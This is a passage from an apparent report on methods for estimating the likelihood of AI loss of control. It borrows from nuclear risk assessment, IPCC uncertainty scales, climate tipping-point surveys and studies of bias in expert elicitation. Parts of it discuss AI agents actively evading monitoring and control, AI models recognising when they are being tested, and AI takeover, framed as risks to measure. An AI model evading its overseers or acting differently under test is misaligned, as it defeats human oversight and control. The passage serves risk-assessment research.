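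Lewis and colleagues found this arbitrary. The independent model was absurdly optimistic, and there was no evidence that the true value lay midway between the two estimates on a scale of powers of ten. An ordinary average of the two gives about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher than that midpoint. They would have preferred to publish a range, if it was narrow enough to be useful.

During a test in Germany, operators of an American-designed reactor found that its emergency shutdown system did not work. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience, and assuming that each failure would go unnoticed for two weeks, Lewis and colleagues estimated that the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times operators needed it. This was four to five times the figure in Rasmussen's study.

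The study also clearly counted some accidents twice. When neighbouring release categories had very different probabilities, Rasmussen's team smoothed the difference by adding to each category 10% of the probability of the categories next to it, without subtracting anything from those. If one category had a frequency of 1 in 100,000 and the next 1 in 100 million, smoothing would raise the smaller figure about a hundredfold, almost entirely with accidents already counted in the other category. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong", but did not think it had changed the overall result much.

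### Stated and actual uncertainty

Lewis and his colleagues could not tell whether the study's probability of a core meltdown was too high or too low, but they were sure that the study understated the uncertainty. Rasmussen's team had said that the true values might differ from theirs by a factor of 5, which the reviewers considered too small. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

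In the industry's reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor concluded that the study's average estimate of risk was most likely 12 times too high and found its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. The two reviews disagreed about the direction of the error but agreed that the stated range was too narrow.

The NRC then withdrew its support for the study's estimate of the overall risk. It no longer regarded the estimate as reliable, according to a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

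The study's ranking of accidents was useful even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk. It had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation paid them too little attention. Six months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted.

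A later NRC study, *Severe Accident Risks*, usually known as NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and treated uncertainty much more thoroughly. The analysts asked panels of experts for ranges on the most important disputed questions. They then ran the whole calculation many times with different values from those ranges, which produced a distribution instead of a single number. The NRC published a draft in 1987 and substantially changed both the analysis and the report after criticism. Two groups of reviewers responded generally positively to the second version, from 1989.

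Repeated calculations of this kind can go wrong if analysts draw every value separately. Suppose a plant has two valves of the same type, and engineers think it equally likely that such valves fail 0.1% of the time or 1.9% of the time. Squaring the average rate of 1% gives a 0.01% chance that both valves fail together. But whichever rate is right applies to both valves, and averaging the chance of a joint failure across the two cases gives 0.018%, almost twice as much. This happens even if neither valve affects the other, because the engineers are uncertain about a failure rate that both valves share.

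The NRC asks companies to account for this "state-of-knowledge correlation" unless they can show that it does not matter. It would matter for AI, because all four likelihoods depend on how capable AI systems become.

### Several reactors at one site

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Hydrogen from one of them passed through shared pipes into a fourth reactor's building and exploded there. Assessments that examined each reactor separately were poorly suited to an accident like this.

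Suppose a site has two reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 50 per million years, and 10 accidents per million years damage both cores. Adding the two frequencies correctly gives 100 damaged cores per million years, but there are only 90 accidents, and in 10 of them the emergency services have to deal with two damaged cores at once. Each reactor meets the guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year, and neither frequency shows that one accident can damage both cores. Although core damage is rare, ignoring the overlap makes the number of accidents 11% too high, because when one core is damaged there is a 20% chance that the other is too.

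To study a whole site, analysts can first list the events that could affect every reactor, such as an earthquake or the loss of the electricity grid. They then estimate how likely a failure in one reactor is to occur in the others too. The NRC (2022) has done a full-scope study of a site with two reactors.

A simpler method is also possible, which is to count real accidents and divide by the number of reactor-years. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) discuss for the NRC whether experience such as Fukushima makes modelling unnecessary. A count gives an average over past reactors, but it does not show which pump a particular plant should replace or how much safer a new type of reactor is. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate even an average.

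### Adding risks known with unequal confidence

A plant's total includes accidents that begin with equipment failures, fires, floods and earthquakes. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, state that adding these hazards is mathematically correct because they are independent. Independent events can still coincide, so adding their probabilities slightly overstates the chance that at least one occurs. For two events that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the excess is only 1 in 10 billion.

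A bigger difficulty is that engineers understand some hazards much better than others. Fire assessments tend to be pessimistic. For example, analysts may assume that a fire disables a safety system because they have not traced where all its cables run. Suppose they estimate that equipment failures would cause core damage 20 times per million years, fires 60 times and earthquakes 10 times. The total of 90 is close to the guideline of 100, and fires look like the main problem. If a more realistic study lowered the fire estimate to 15, the total would fall to 45 and equipment failures would be the largest contributor.

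Despite this, Drouin and colleagues recommend giving the decision maker the total as well as the result for each hazard, and identifying any pessimistic assumptions that could affect the decision. If those assumptions alone push the total over a guideline, the company can do a more detailed analysis.

They also warn against adding together measures of importance, which show how much a component contributes to the risk. Suppose a perfect pump would prevent 30% of the core damage from equipment failures and 5% of the core damage from fires. With the original estimates, it would prevent 6 of the 20 accidents from equipment failures and 3 of the 60 from fires. That is 9 of 80 accidents, or about 11%, whereas adding the two percentages would give 35%.

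### What carries over to AI

AI assessors could borrow the nested pair of measures. Not every takeover involves active evasion, but those that do are a subset of the active evasion cases. Active evasion occurs in 15 of the 100 invented futures, and 5 of those 15 also contain a takeover. An assessment could report "active evasion, 15%, including 5% with takeover". If a government then made its armed forces harder for escaped AI agents to seize, the 5% might fall while the 15% stayed the same.

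Copying the event trees themselves would be much harder. Engineers design reactors, so they know which safety systems are meant to keep a broken pipe from leading to a damaged core. Developers train AI models and do not design their inner workings in the same way. The NRC also expects an assessment to match the plant as built and operated. Reactors operate for decades, but companies replace AI models within months, and an event tree for one model might not fit the next.

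Data on components are also scarcer for AI. Engineers can count how often a type of pump fails, although Lewis and colleagues questioned whether pumps would behave the same way in the extreme conditions of an accident. It is similarly uncertain whether AI models would behave the same way outside tests, because they may recognise when they are being tested.

Event trees and fault trees are harder to apply to oversight erosion and over-reliance, for two further reasons. First, they work best with yes-or-no questions, and oversight erodes by degrees. Lewis and colleagues gave fire as an example of something that does not fit, because fires vary in how serious they are and how early people put them out. Second, oversight erosion and over-reliance depend on how organisations behave, and the NRC concedes that risk assessments cannot explicitly measure the effect of an organisation's performance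 even at nuclear plants. An event tree is therefore most promising for active evasion, where the questions are more definite: whether an agent tries to evade control, whether the monitoring detects the attempt and whether the operator can stop it.

Nuclear engineers also agree on the end state they want to prevent, which is core damage. They count it the same way whether a flood or a tired operator caused it. People who write AI assessments would first have to agree on four end states.

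Where data were missing, Rasmussen's team relied on expert judgement. Lewis and colleagues accepted this for individual steps that resembled things the experts had seen before, and noted that nobody had guessed the overall probability of a meltdown directly. They advised extra caution where the experts had no experience. Some steps towards active evasion are familiar enough for such judgements. Suppose experts think that monitoring misses between 1% and 20% of attempts at evasion, and that operators then fail to stop half of those. Between 0.5% and 10% of attempts would succeed, and an assessor should report that whole range.

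## How climate science reports hazards that overlap

Nuclear engineers sort accidents so that they can add the results together. Climate scientists mostly assess hazards one at a time, although a single hot, dry summer can bring a heatwave, a drought and wildfires. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, produces the main assessments by reviewing published research for governments. It has completed six rounds of reports and plans to finish the seventh by late 2029, according to a press release.

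### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors judge each finding separately, using one scale for likelihood and another for confidence, rather than giving one likelihood for "dangerous climate change". Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) defined both scales in their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Before then, the groups that write the reports expressed uncertainty in different ways. In the Fourth Assessment, the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, while the group on impacts used both likelihood and confidence, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017). The IPCC kept the 2010 procedure for its Sixth Assessment.

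| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of these terms are nested categories. "Likely" covers 66–100%, so every very likely outcome is also likely. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, because the term means that the probability lies near the middle. When authors know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer the numbers to the words.

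Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how much experts agree. It is not a probability, so someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Authors may state a likelihood only if they know enough about the matter. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases.

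| What the authors know | What they may report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known, or the quantity is ambiguous | Only how much evidence and agreement there is |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
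| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

The IPCC sometimes gives a likelihood with only medium confidence. In *Climate tipping points and expert judgment*, the philosophers Lam and Majszak (2022) quote one such finding from the Sixth Assessment, that rainfall over land has "likely" increased since 1950. They also describe how IPCC authors correct for the weaknesses of computer models. If 90% of the models' results for future temperature fall within a range, that range would normally count as "very likely", but the IPCC calls it only "likely" because the models do not capture all the uncertainty. Anyone who uses laboratory tests to estimate the likelihood of active evasion could also allow for extra uncertainty, by widening their range to account for AI models that recognise a test.

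Under these rules, an AI assessment probably could not state a likelihood of takeover. The processes are poorly understood and experts disagree, so its authors would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what the outcome depends on. They might be able to say more about active evasion, because tests and incidents at least show the direction of change. They could base a probability on a formal survey of experts, but they would still need high confidence in the result.

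Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise assessors to judge and report cause and effect separately when one finding depends on another. They recommend this particularly where the cause is uncertain but the effect would be grave and nearly certain. For example, assessors might doubt that AI agents will run most of a country's electricity grid by 2035, but be sure that a country with such a grid could not do without the agents. A single likelihood for over-reliance would hide the second judgement, which is the one a grid operator needs before signing a contract.

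### One word for several droughts

"Drought" is ambiguous in much the same way as "loss of control". The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) lists competing definitions. Under one, a drought is a prolonged absence or marked deficiency of precipitation. Another requires the deficiency to cause a water shortage for some activity or group, so the same dry spell could be a drought in a farming region but not in an uninhabited desert.

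Scientists now classify droughts by what is short of water. Meteorological drought is a lack of rain or snow, and hydrological drought means low rivers, lakes or reservoirs. Agricultural drought harms crops, usually through dry soil, and ecological drought harms natural ecosystems by depriving plants of water, according to UW Pressbooks' *Topics from Chapter 11*, a university summary of the IPCC's work on extremes.

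These droughts often occur together, but their likelihoods can change differently. Suppose rainfall in a valley stays the same for 50 years while the air warms by 2 °C. Warmer air draws more water out of the soil, so agricultural drought becomes more common, but meteorological drought does not because rainfall hasn't changed. If farmers then pump water from the river to save their crops, hydrological drought becomes more common too. If an assessor reported only that "drought" had increased, readers could wrongly conclude that meteorological drought had also increased.

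The IPCC's main statements about past trends changed considerably over 14 years.

| Report | Statement about drought |
|---|---|
| Fourth Assessment, 2007 | The area affected by drought has likely increased in many regions since the 1970s |
| Special report on extremes, 2012 | Medium confidence that some regions have had longer and more intense droughts, while droughts elsewhere have become less frequent, less intense or shorter |
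| Fifth Assessment, 2013 | Low confidence in a global trend; high confidence that droughts have likely increased in the Mediterranean and West Africa and likely decreased in central North America and northwest Australia |
| Sixth Assessment, 2021 | Medium confidence that human-caused climate change has contributed to more agricultural and ecological drought in some regions |

The Fourth Assessment relied heavily on the Palmer Drought Severity Index, which uses rainfall and temperature to estimate how dry the land is. Other indices can show different trends. According to a passage from the Fifth Assessment that appears in Fandom's *Extreme Events*, this was one reason the 2012 report expressed less confidence than its predecessors, along with a lack of direct observations and differences between regions. *Changes in climate extremes and their impacts on the natural physical environment*, the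 2012 report's chapter on extremes by Seneviratne, Nicholls and colleagues (2012), found that the trend depended on how drought was defined. The lower confidence did not mean that droughts had become rarer.

In a poster on drought, the IPCC (2016) reports the Fifth Assessment's regional trends with high confidence, but has low confidence that human influence has changed drought over the world's land as a whole. A reader who saw only one of these findings could easily be misled. The regional trend for West Africa also needs a caveat, because a severe drought in the Sahel in the 1970s dominates it.

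By 2021, the IPCC had moved from low confidence in a human influence on global drought to medium confidence in a human influence on agricultural and ecological drought in some regions. New research explains some of that change, but the IPCC was also answering a narrower question. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the IPCC's summary concentrates on soil moisture because the evidence of human influence is strong for the atmosphere's demand for water from the soil, but not for total rainfall. The post also warns that the Palmer drought index does not work well in a changing climate, and that averaging over too large an area can lead to false conclusions.

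The Sixth Assessment's wording still needed correcting. A list of changes to the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 11*, its chapter on extremes, replaces "drying trends" with "increases in meteorological droughts". Elsewhere, a phrase about water availability in the dry season became one about agricultural and ecological droughts. One of the report's figures covers only agricultural and ecological drought, and its caption directs readers to the same chapter for the other two types.

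AI assessors could copy this practice with little effort. Whenever they write that the likelihood of loss of control has risen, they could name the notion they mean, and in the caption of a chart of over-reliance, they could note where to find active evasion. If they changed a definition between editions, they could apply both the old and the new one to the same evidence to show how much of the change in likelihood came from the wording. Suppose the likelihood of oversight erosion rose from 20% to 30% between editions, but the old definition applied to the new evidence gave 22%. Only 2 of the 10 percentage points would then come from the new evidence, and the other 8 would come from the new definition.

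### Compound events

Separate statements about heat and drought do not show how often the two coincide. Suppose a region has an extreme heatwave in one summer out of 10 and a severe drought equally often. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in 100 years. But dry soil heats up faster because it has less water to evaporate, so perhaps 40% of the summers with a heatwave also have a drought. The two would then coincide once in 25 years, four times as often as a farmer who assumed independence would expect.

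IPCC authors call combinations of hazards compound events. Seneviratne and colleagues used the term in three senses. Two or more extremes may occur at the same time or in succession, as when a second storm hits before a city has repaired its flood defences. Existing conditions may make an extreme worse, as when heavy rain falls on ground that is already saturated. Or events that are not extreme alone may combine into an extreme, as when a moderate storm surge holds back a moderately swollen river, which then floods a town.

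The IPCC's *Weather and Climate Extreme Events in a Changing Climate* (2021), a chapter of the Sixth Assessment, covers compound events alongside heat, heavy rain, floods, droughts and storms. In the summary for policymakers, the IPCC found that human influence has likely increased the chance of compound extreme events since the 1950s. It had high confidence that heatwaves and droughts coincide more often worldwide. It had medium confidence that weather favouring wildfires has become more frequent in some regions, and that floods with more than one cause have become more frequent in some places.

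The IPCC covers only combinations of hazards that do unusual damage or that scientists have studied, and it often reports only whether a combination has become more frequent. Such statements are not enough to calculate how likely it is that at least one hazard occurs, but governments can still use them to see which disasters to expect together. They also require far less evidence than a full set of joint probabilities.

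Four notions of loss of control can combine in 11 ways. An AI assessment could give separate statements on two or three of these combinations, such as an AI agent that evades control inside a service that cannot run without the agent. Even a statement such as "this combination has become more likely since the last edition (medium confidence)" would be useful to a ministry deciding whether to keep manual backups.

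### Five major climate shifts

In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) studied five parts of the climate that may have tipping points. They asked experts for probabilities, including how one event would affect another. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in a driver, such as global temperature, causes a disproportionately large response. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts completed a computer-based questionnaire; 43 gave probabilities and nine declined to give any.

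Kriegler and colleagues defined each shift by its final state.

| Shift | Final state | Gave probabilities | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat north | Sinking of cold water stops for good in the Labrador Sea, and the deep flow from the Nordic seas falls by at least 80% | 16 | 6 |
| Greenland ice sheet | Greenland is largely free of ice | 13 | 2 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | West Antarctica becomes a group of islands | 14 | 1 |
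| Amazon rainforest | At least half of its area becomes seasonal forest, savannah or grassland | 10 | 4 |
| El Niño | The tropical Pacific's average state becomes more like an El Niño | 10 | 4 |

Experts could choose the shifts they felt competent to judge, and they could decline to give a probability for two reasons. Some thought a probability was inappropriate, for instance because models gave inconclusive results, and others did not think the shift would be dangerous. The questionnaire also included the death of northern forests and a decline in the carbon that oceans absorb, but the experts considered these more speculative, and the main results exclude them.

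Two details of the definitions matter for AI. People could destroy the Amazon by cutting it down even if the climate didn't change, so experts had to assume that deforestation would never exceed 20% of the current forest. For the same reason, the draft definition of active evasion covers only AI systems that nobody told to evade control. Kriegler and colleagues also had to change the definition of the El Niño shift during the survey, after some experts judged the original event remote. They excluded the answer of one expert who responded only to the old definition.

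Each expert judged the shifts under three ranges of warming since 2000: below 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and above 4 °C. Experts estimated the probability that warming would trigger each shift by 2200, meaning that it would start the shift or make it inevitable. The shift did not have to be complete by then, because an ice sheet can take far longer to melt.

The experts gave probability intervals instead of single numbers. Using the program, each expert first indicated whether triggering the shift was more likely than not, and which of the IPCC's verbal labels conflicted with their view. They then entered a lowest and a highest probability. The program checked the answers for consistency, and experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

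The two ends of an interval correspond to the prices at which an expert would buy or sell a bet. If a ticket pays $1 when the Greenland ice sheet passes its tipping point, an expert with an interval of 20% to 70% would pay at most 20 cents for it and would sell it for no less than 70 cents. At prices in between, she would not bet. An expert with an interval of 0% to 100% would refuse every bet, which expresses complete ignorance.

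A third of the experts' intervals covered at least half of the range from 0% to 100%, and among the leading experts on each shift the proportion was 38%. But the low ends of the intervals still tended to be higher for greater warming. Experts gave 0% as their lowest probability in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming. For warming above 4 °C, most experts gave a lowest probability of at least 10% for each of the five shifts, and at least 50% for Greenland and the Amazon.

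### From five intervals to one total

Kriegler and colleagues also asked how triggering one shift would affect the probability of another. Five shifts form 20 ordered pairs, because the effect of losing Greenland's ice sheet on the Atlantic circulation differs from the reverse effect. For 12 of these pairs, most respondents expected some effect, and for 7 of the 12 they expected the first shift to make the second more probable. They also estimated the lowest and highest factor by which the probability would change. For example, they estimated that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet would multiply the probability of losing Greenland's by between 1 and 2.

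Such factors limit the overlap and so raise the lower bound on the probability of at least one shift. Suppose shift A has a probability of 30% and shift B 20%. With no further information, B might occur only in futures that also contain A, so the probability of at least one shift could be as low as 30%. If A at most doubles the probability of B, then B occurs in at most 40% of the futures with A. The overlap is then at most 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, and the probability of at least one shift is at least 30% + 20% − 12% = 38%. The real calculation covered five shifts with uncertain probabilities and also tracked which shift came first.

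Before calculating the total, Kriegler and colleagues averaged the intervals of the leading experts on each shift. They first weighted the experts equally, then let the weights vary by up to 100%, so that an expert could count for nothing or for twice as much as usual. For each shift, they chose the weights that gave the lowest possible average for the bottom of the interval and the highest possible average for the top. Suppose four experts' lowest probabilities are 0%, 10%, 50% and 80%. The ordinary average is 35%, but it falls to 5% if the two lowest answers count double and the other two don't count at all.

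This table gives the lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five shifts.

| Warming since 2000 | Equal weights | Weights that vary by up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

Kriegler and colleagues put the more cautious figures of 16% and 56% in their abstract. They also tested many combinations of individual experts, one for each shift, and the cautious intervals contained the results for at least 96% of these combinations.

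They did calculate upper bounds, but all were about 100%, and therefore useless, except one of 86% for low warming with equal weights. Upper bounds quickly become uninformative when there are several events and experts are unsure about each. If the highest credible probability for each of five shifts is 60%, the probabilities sum to 300%, and the probability of at least one shift would be 99% even if the shifts were independent.

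The 16% is therefore a lower bound rather than a best estimate, and the experts' answers were compatible with almost any higher probability. A lower bound can still change a decision, because a government that had planned on a 1% risk would know that its plan was inconsistent with what these experts believed. AI assessors could publish a similar bound without asking about overlaps, by applying Boole's lower limit to the lowest probability that experts find credible for each notion.

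The method has weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, so scientists who worried about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Asking about seven major shifts may also have made each seem more plausible, though experts who doubted a shift could give it a lowest probability of zero. To keep the question simple, Kriegler and colleagues asked for only one range of factors for each pair of shifts, regardless of the amount of warming. A factor of 2 makes sense when the second shift has a probability of 20%, but it would raise a probability of 60% to an impossible 120%.

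### Later work on the same survey

Many later studies rely on these answers. Lam and Majszak note that papers on interacting tipping points very often refer to one of a few expert surveys, and that scientists use expert judgement even to decide which tipping points exist. They cite two studies that use the 2009 results, one on climate policy and one on domino effects. If the 2009 experts all overlooked something, the later studies would have the same gap, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

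Lam and Majszak want scientists to keep using expert judgement, which can correct for gaps in climate models. The models may lack important mechanisms, and scientists tune them to observations that may include no tipping. Modellers also tend to discard simulations that show abrupt changes. Lam and Majszak ask, however, whether expert judgement counts as a scientific result in its own right. They also distinguish high uncertainty, where experts still agree on how the system works and what could happen, from deep uncertainty, where they agree on neither. Some tipping points fall under deep uncertainty, but the IPCC's scales do not separate the two. It is also unclear who counts as an expert on a question that involves several disciplines. These problems apply to AI takeover at least as much as to ice sheets.

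Armstrong McKay and colleagues make a related complaint in *Updated assessment of climate tipping elements*. Much of the discussion still relied on a list of tipping elements that dated from a 2005 expert exercise, and authors used the term "tipping point" inconsistently. Some supposed global tipping points were only regional, and others had no threshold at all. The team therefore reclassified each candidate under a clear definition.

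Simulations offer another way to find the probability of at least one shift. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* describes a model of four interacting elements, those in the 2009 survey except El Niño. Each emissions scenario has nine temperature paths, and the model ran each path with 11,000 combinations of uncertain thresholds, timescales and interaction strengths. The risk is the percentage of runs in which at least one element tips. Each run counts once however many elements tip in it, so there are no overlaps to subtract.

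Adding separate likelihoods would also be misleading for the model in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025). Of its simulations, 32% contain the tipping of a single element, 29% a cascade of three and 19% a cascade of four. These events alone involve 32 + 87 + 76 = 195 tipped elements per 100 simulations, so the elements' separate likelihoods would add up to at least 195%.

*A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, a 2025 preprint by Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, directly models collapse probabilities for eight tipping elements and El Niño. Each element is either intact or degraded, and its yearly probability of collapse rises with global temperature and with the probability that its neighbours have already collapsed. Most interactions make collapse more likely. Coral reefs will probably have collapsed by 2100 even in the most optimistic emissions scenario,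 but the interactions matter most after 2100.

The interaction strengths come from a 2024 literature review that builds on the 2009 survey. Bara and colleagues criticise earlier models for adding the experts' factors to a physical quantity, when the experts had meant them to multiply a probability. Their own formula may have a similar problem. It multiplies an element's probability of collapse by 1 + (factor × probability that the neighbour has collapsed). If an element has a 1% chance of collapse each year and its neighbour has certainly collapsed, a factor of 2 should raise the chance to 2%, but the formula as printed in the preprint gives 1% × (1 + 2 × 1) = 3%.

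The model also tracks only each element's probability of collapse, not which elements collapse together. It can therefore give separate likelihoods that account for interactions, but not the likelihood that at least one element collapses. To estimate that, an assessor needs something like the four-element simulations, which record the full combination of collapses in each run.

### A common driver

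Climate experts agree that warming drives all five shifts, and they can measure it in degrees. An expert on ice can therefore say what 3 °C of warming would do to Greenland without forecasting how much coal China will burn. Economists and energy analysts can estimate the warming separately, and someone else can combine the two estimates. If low, medium and high warming had probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, the floors of 0%, 16% and 56% would give an overall floor of about 14%.

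AI has no single equivalent of temperature, because takeover and active evasion depend strongly on what AI systems can do, while over-reliance depends more on how widely people use them. A country could become dependent on mediocre AI systems, and a very capable system might escape from a laboratory before it was widely used. Assessors would probably need two scales, one for capability and one for adoption. Three levels on each scale would give nine scenarios, so assessing four notions of loss of control would require 36 likelihoods. Two or three well-chosen scenarios would be more realistic, provided that the assessors explained their choice.

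Climate scientists also have physical models of oceans, ice and the atmosphere, and instruments that measure rain, soil moisture and rivers. Nobody has a comparable model of how a society loses control of AI, and few organisations measure how well their supervisors would catch an AI system's errors. The gap is smaller for tipping points, where models are weak and scientists depend on expert judgement. The 2009 survey is therefore a closer precedent for takeover than the IPCC's findings on drought. Assessments of over-reliance could become more like those of drought if governments began to measure over-reliance regularly.

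The survey's focus on triggering would be a poor choice for AI. An ice sheet's decline follows physical laws, so scientists may be able to work out decades later when it became inevitable. Whether an AI takeover has become inevitable depends on what people might still do to prevent it, and experts could argue about that indefinitely. An AI survey should ask whether a defined state will exist by a given date, so that auditors can check the answer then.

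## Asking experts for the likelihood of each notion

Experts' answers depend on what else the questionnaire lists, even if every question describes a checkable state and gives a date. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, deaths and the weather. Their findings matter here because splitting loss of control into four notions changes the list.

### The car that would not start

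In the best-known experiment, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. It presented the causes as a fault tree, the kind of diagram that nuclear engineers use, with six main branches and a seventh for all other problems. For every 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, participants estimated how many delays each branch caused, and their answers had to add up to 100. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the instructions.

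One group of students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups each saw a tree with three branches missing, and should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The table shows their average answers.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Not shown | 35.7 |
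| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Not shown | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

With the first short tree, the students should have assigned 39 more delays to "other", but they assigned about 6 more and gave the rest to the branches still shown.

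The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Those who saw the first short tree put 21.5 delays under "other", but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied that 44.1 belonged there. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which may be a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 40% of the missing delays to "other", compared with 16% and 28% for the two groups of students, although only 29 mechanics took part and the difference could be due to chance.

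In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. A survey that left out over-reliance could therefore produce too low a figure for loss of control as a whole. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. If a questionnaire divided active evasion into hiding from monitoring and resisting shutdown, but kept over-reliance as one item, experts would probably give evasion a higher likelihood.

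Separate likelihoods avoid part of this problem. They don't have to add up to 100%, so an expert who overlooks one notion doesn't need to add its probability to the others.

### Parts that outweigh the whole

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In one of their experiments, participants put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other participants judged natural causes of death separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

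The theory gives each description a "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a questionnaire replaces A with two parts, A₁ and A₂, that cannot both occur, their combined support is at least as great as that of the whole:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

For example, suppose "people lose control of AI" has a support of 2 in an expert's mind and "people keep control" has 8, so she answers 2/10, or 20%. If the questionnaire instead mentions takeover and lesser losses of control separately, each may remind her of something she had overlooked, and their combined support may be 3. Her answer would then rise to 3/11, or 27%, without any new evidence. If the questionnaire also lists ways in which people might keep control, such as a ban on dangerous systems or a technical solution,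 support for keeping control may rise to 12, which would bring her answer back to 3/15, or 20%.

Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by more when evidence fits several hypotheses at once. Much of the evidence on AI fits several hypotheses. An expert who has just read about the Hugging Face breach, for example, may raise her estimates for active evasion, oversight erosion and takeover, all because of the same incident.

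When two answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but assessors can't tell from the inconsistency which to prefer. In the mortality statistics that Slovic and colleagues print, diseases cause about 92% of deaths, so the 73% was closer to the truth than the 58%. The detailed question reminded people of common diseases that they would otherwise have neglected. But a list of rare accidents would also have raised the judged probability of accidental death, which was already too high.

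The inconsistency is also harder to see for loss of control. Natural causes of death are exclusive, so their probabilities should add up exactly to the probability of a natural death. But the four notions overlap, so their likelihoods should normally add up to more than the likelihood that at least one occurs. An expert could therefore exaggerate all four and still give a likelihood for at least one that is consistent with them.

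### The pull towards equal shares

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's probabilities are biased towards equal shares for whichever categories a questionnaire lists. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by treating the listed events as equally likely and then adjust too little. They found this bias in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes designing such questions, showed it too.

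A yes-or-no question has two categories, so it pulls answers towards 50%. The pull can also depend on how someone pictures the question. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier work by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, discusses the example of judging how likely Sunday is to be the hottest day of the week. Someone may start from 1/2 if she considers only whether or not it will be, but from 1/7 if she compares Sunday with each of the other six days.

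A simple model treats an expert's answer as a weighted average of an equal share and her own belief:

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

Here n is the number of categories and w is the strength of the pull. The table applies the model to the invented likelihoods used earlier, with w = 0.2 and a yes-or-no question about each notion.

| Notion | Belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 14% |
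| Active evasion | 15% | 22% |
| Oversight erosion | 20% | 26% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 34% |

The order stays the same, but the likelihood of takeover almost triples while that of over-reliance barely changes. The expert thinks over-reliance is six times as likely as takeover, but someone relying on her answers would think it less than two and a half times as likely. Separate questions therefore most exaggerate the likelihood of the rarest notion, which for loss of control is also the most serious.

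Random mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose an expert considers 100 possible futures, 5 of which contain a takeover, and has a 10% chance of misjudging each one. On average, she wrongly includes 9.5 of the 95 futures without a takeover and misses 0.5 of the 5 with one, so she counts 14. A larger panel would not cancel out this error, because every expert's mistakes tend to raise the count.

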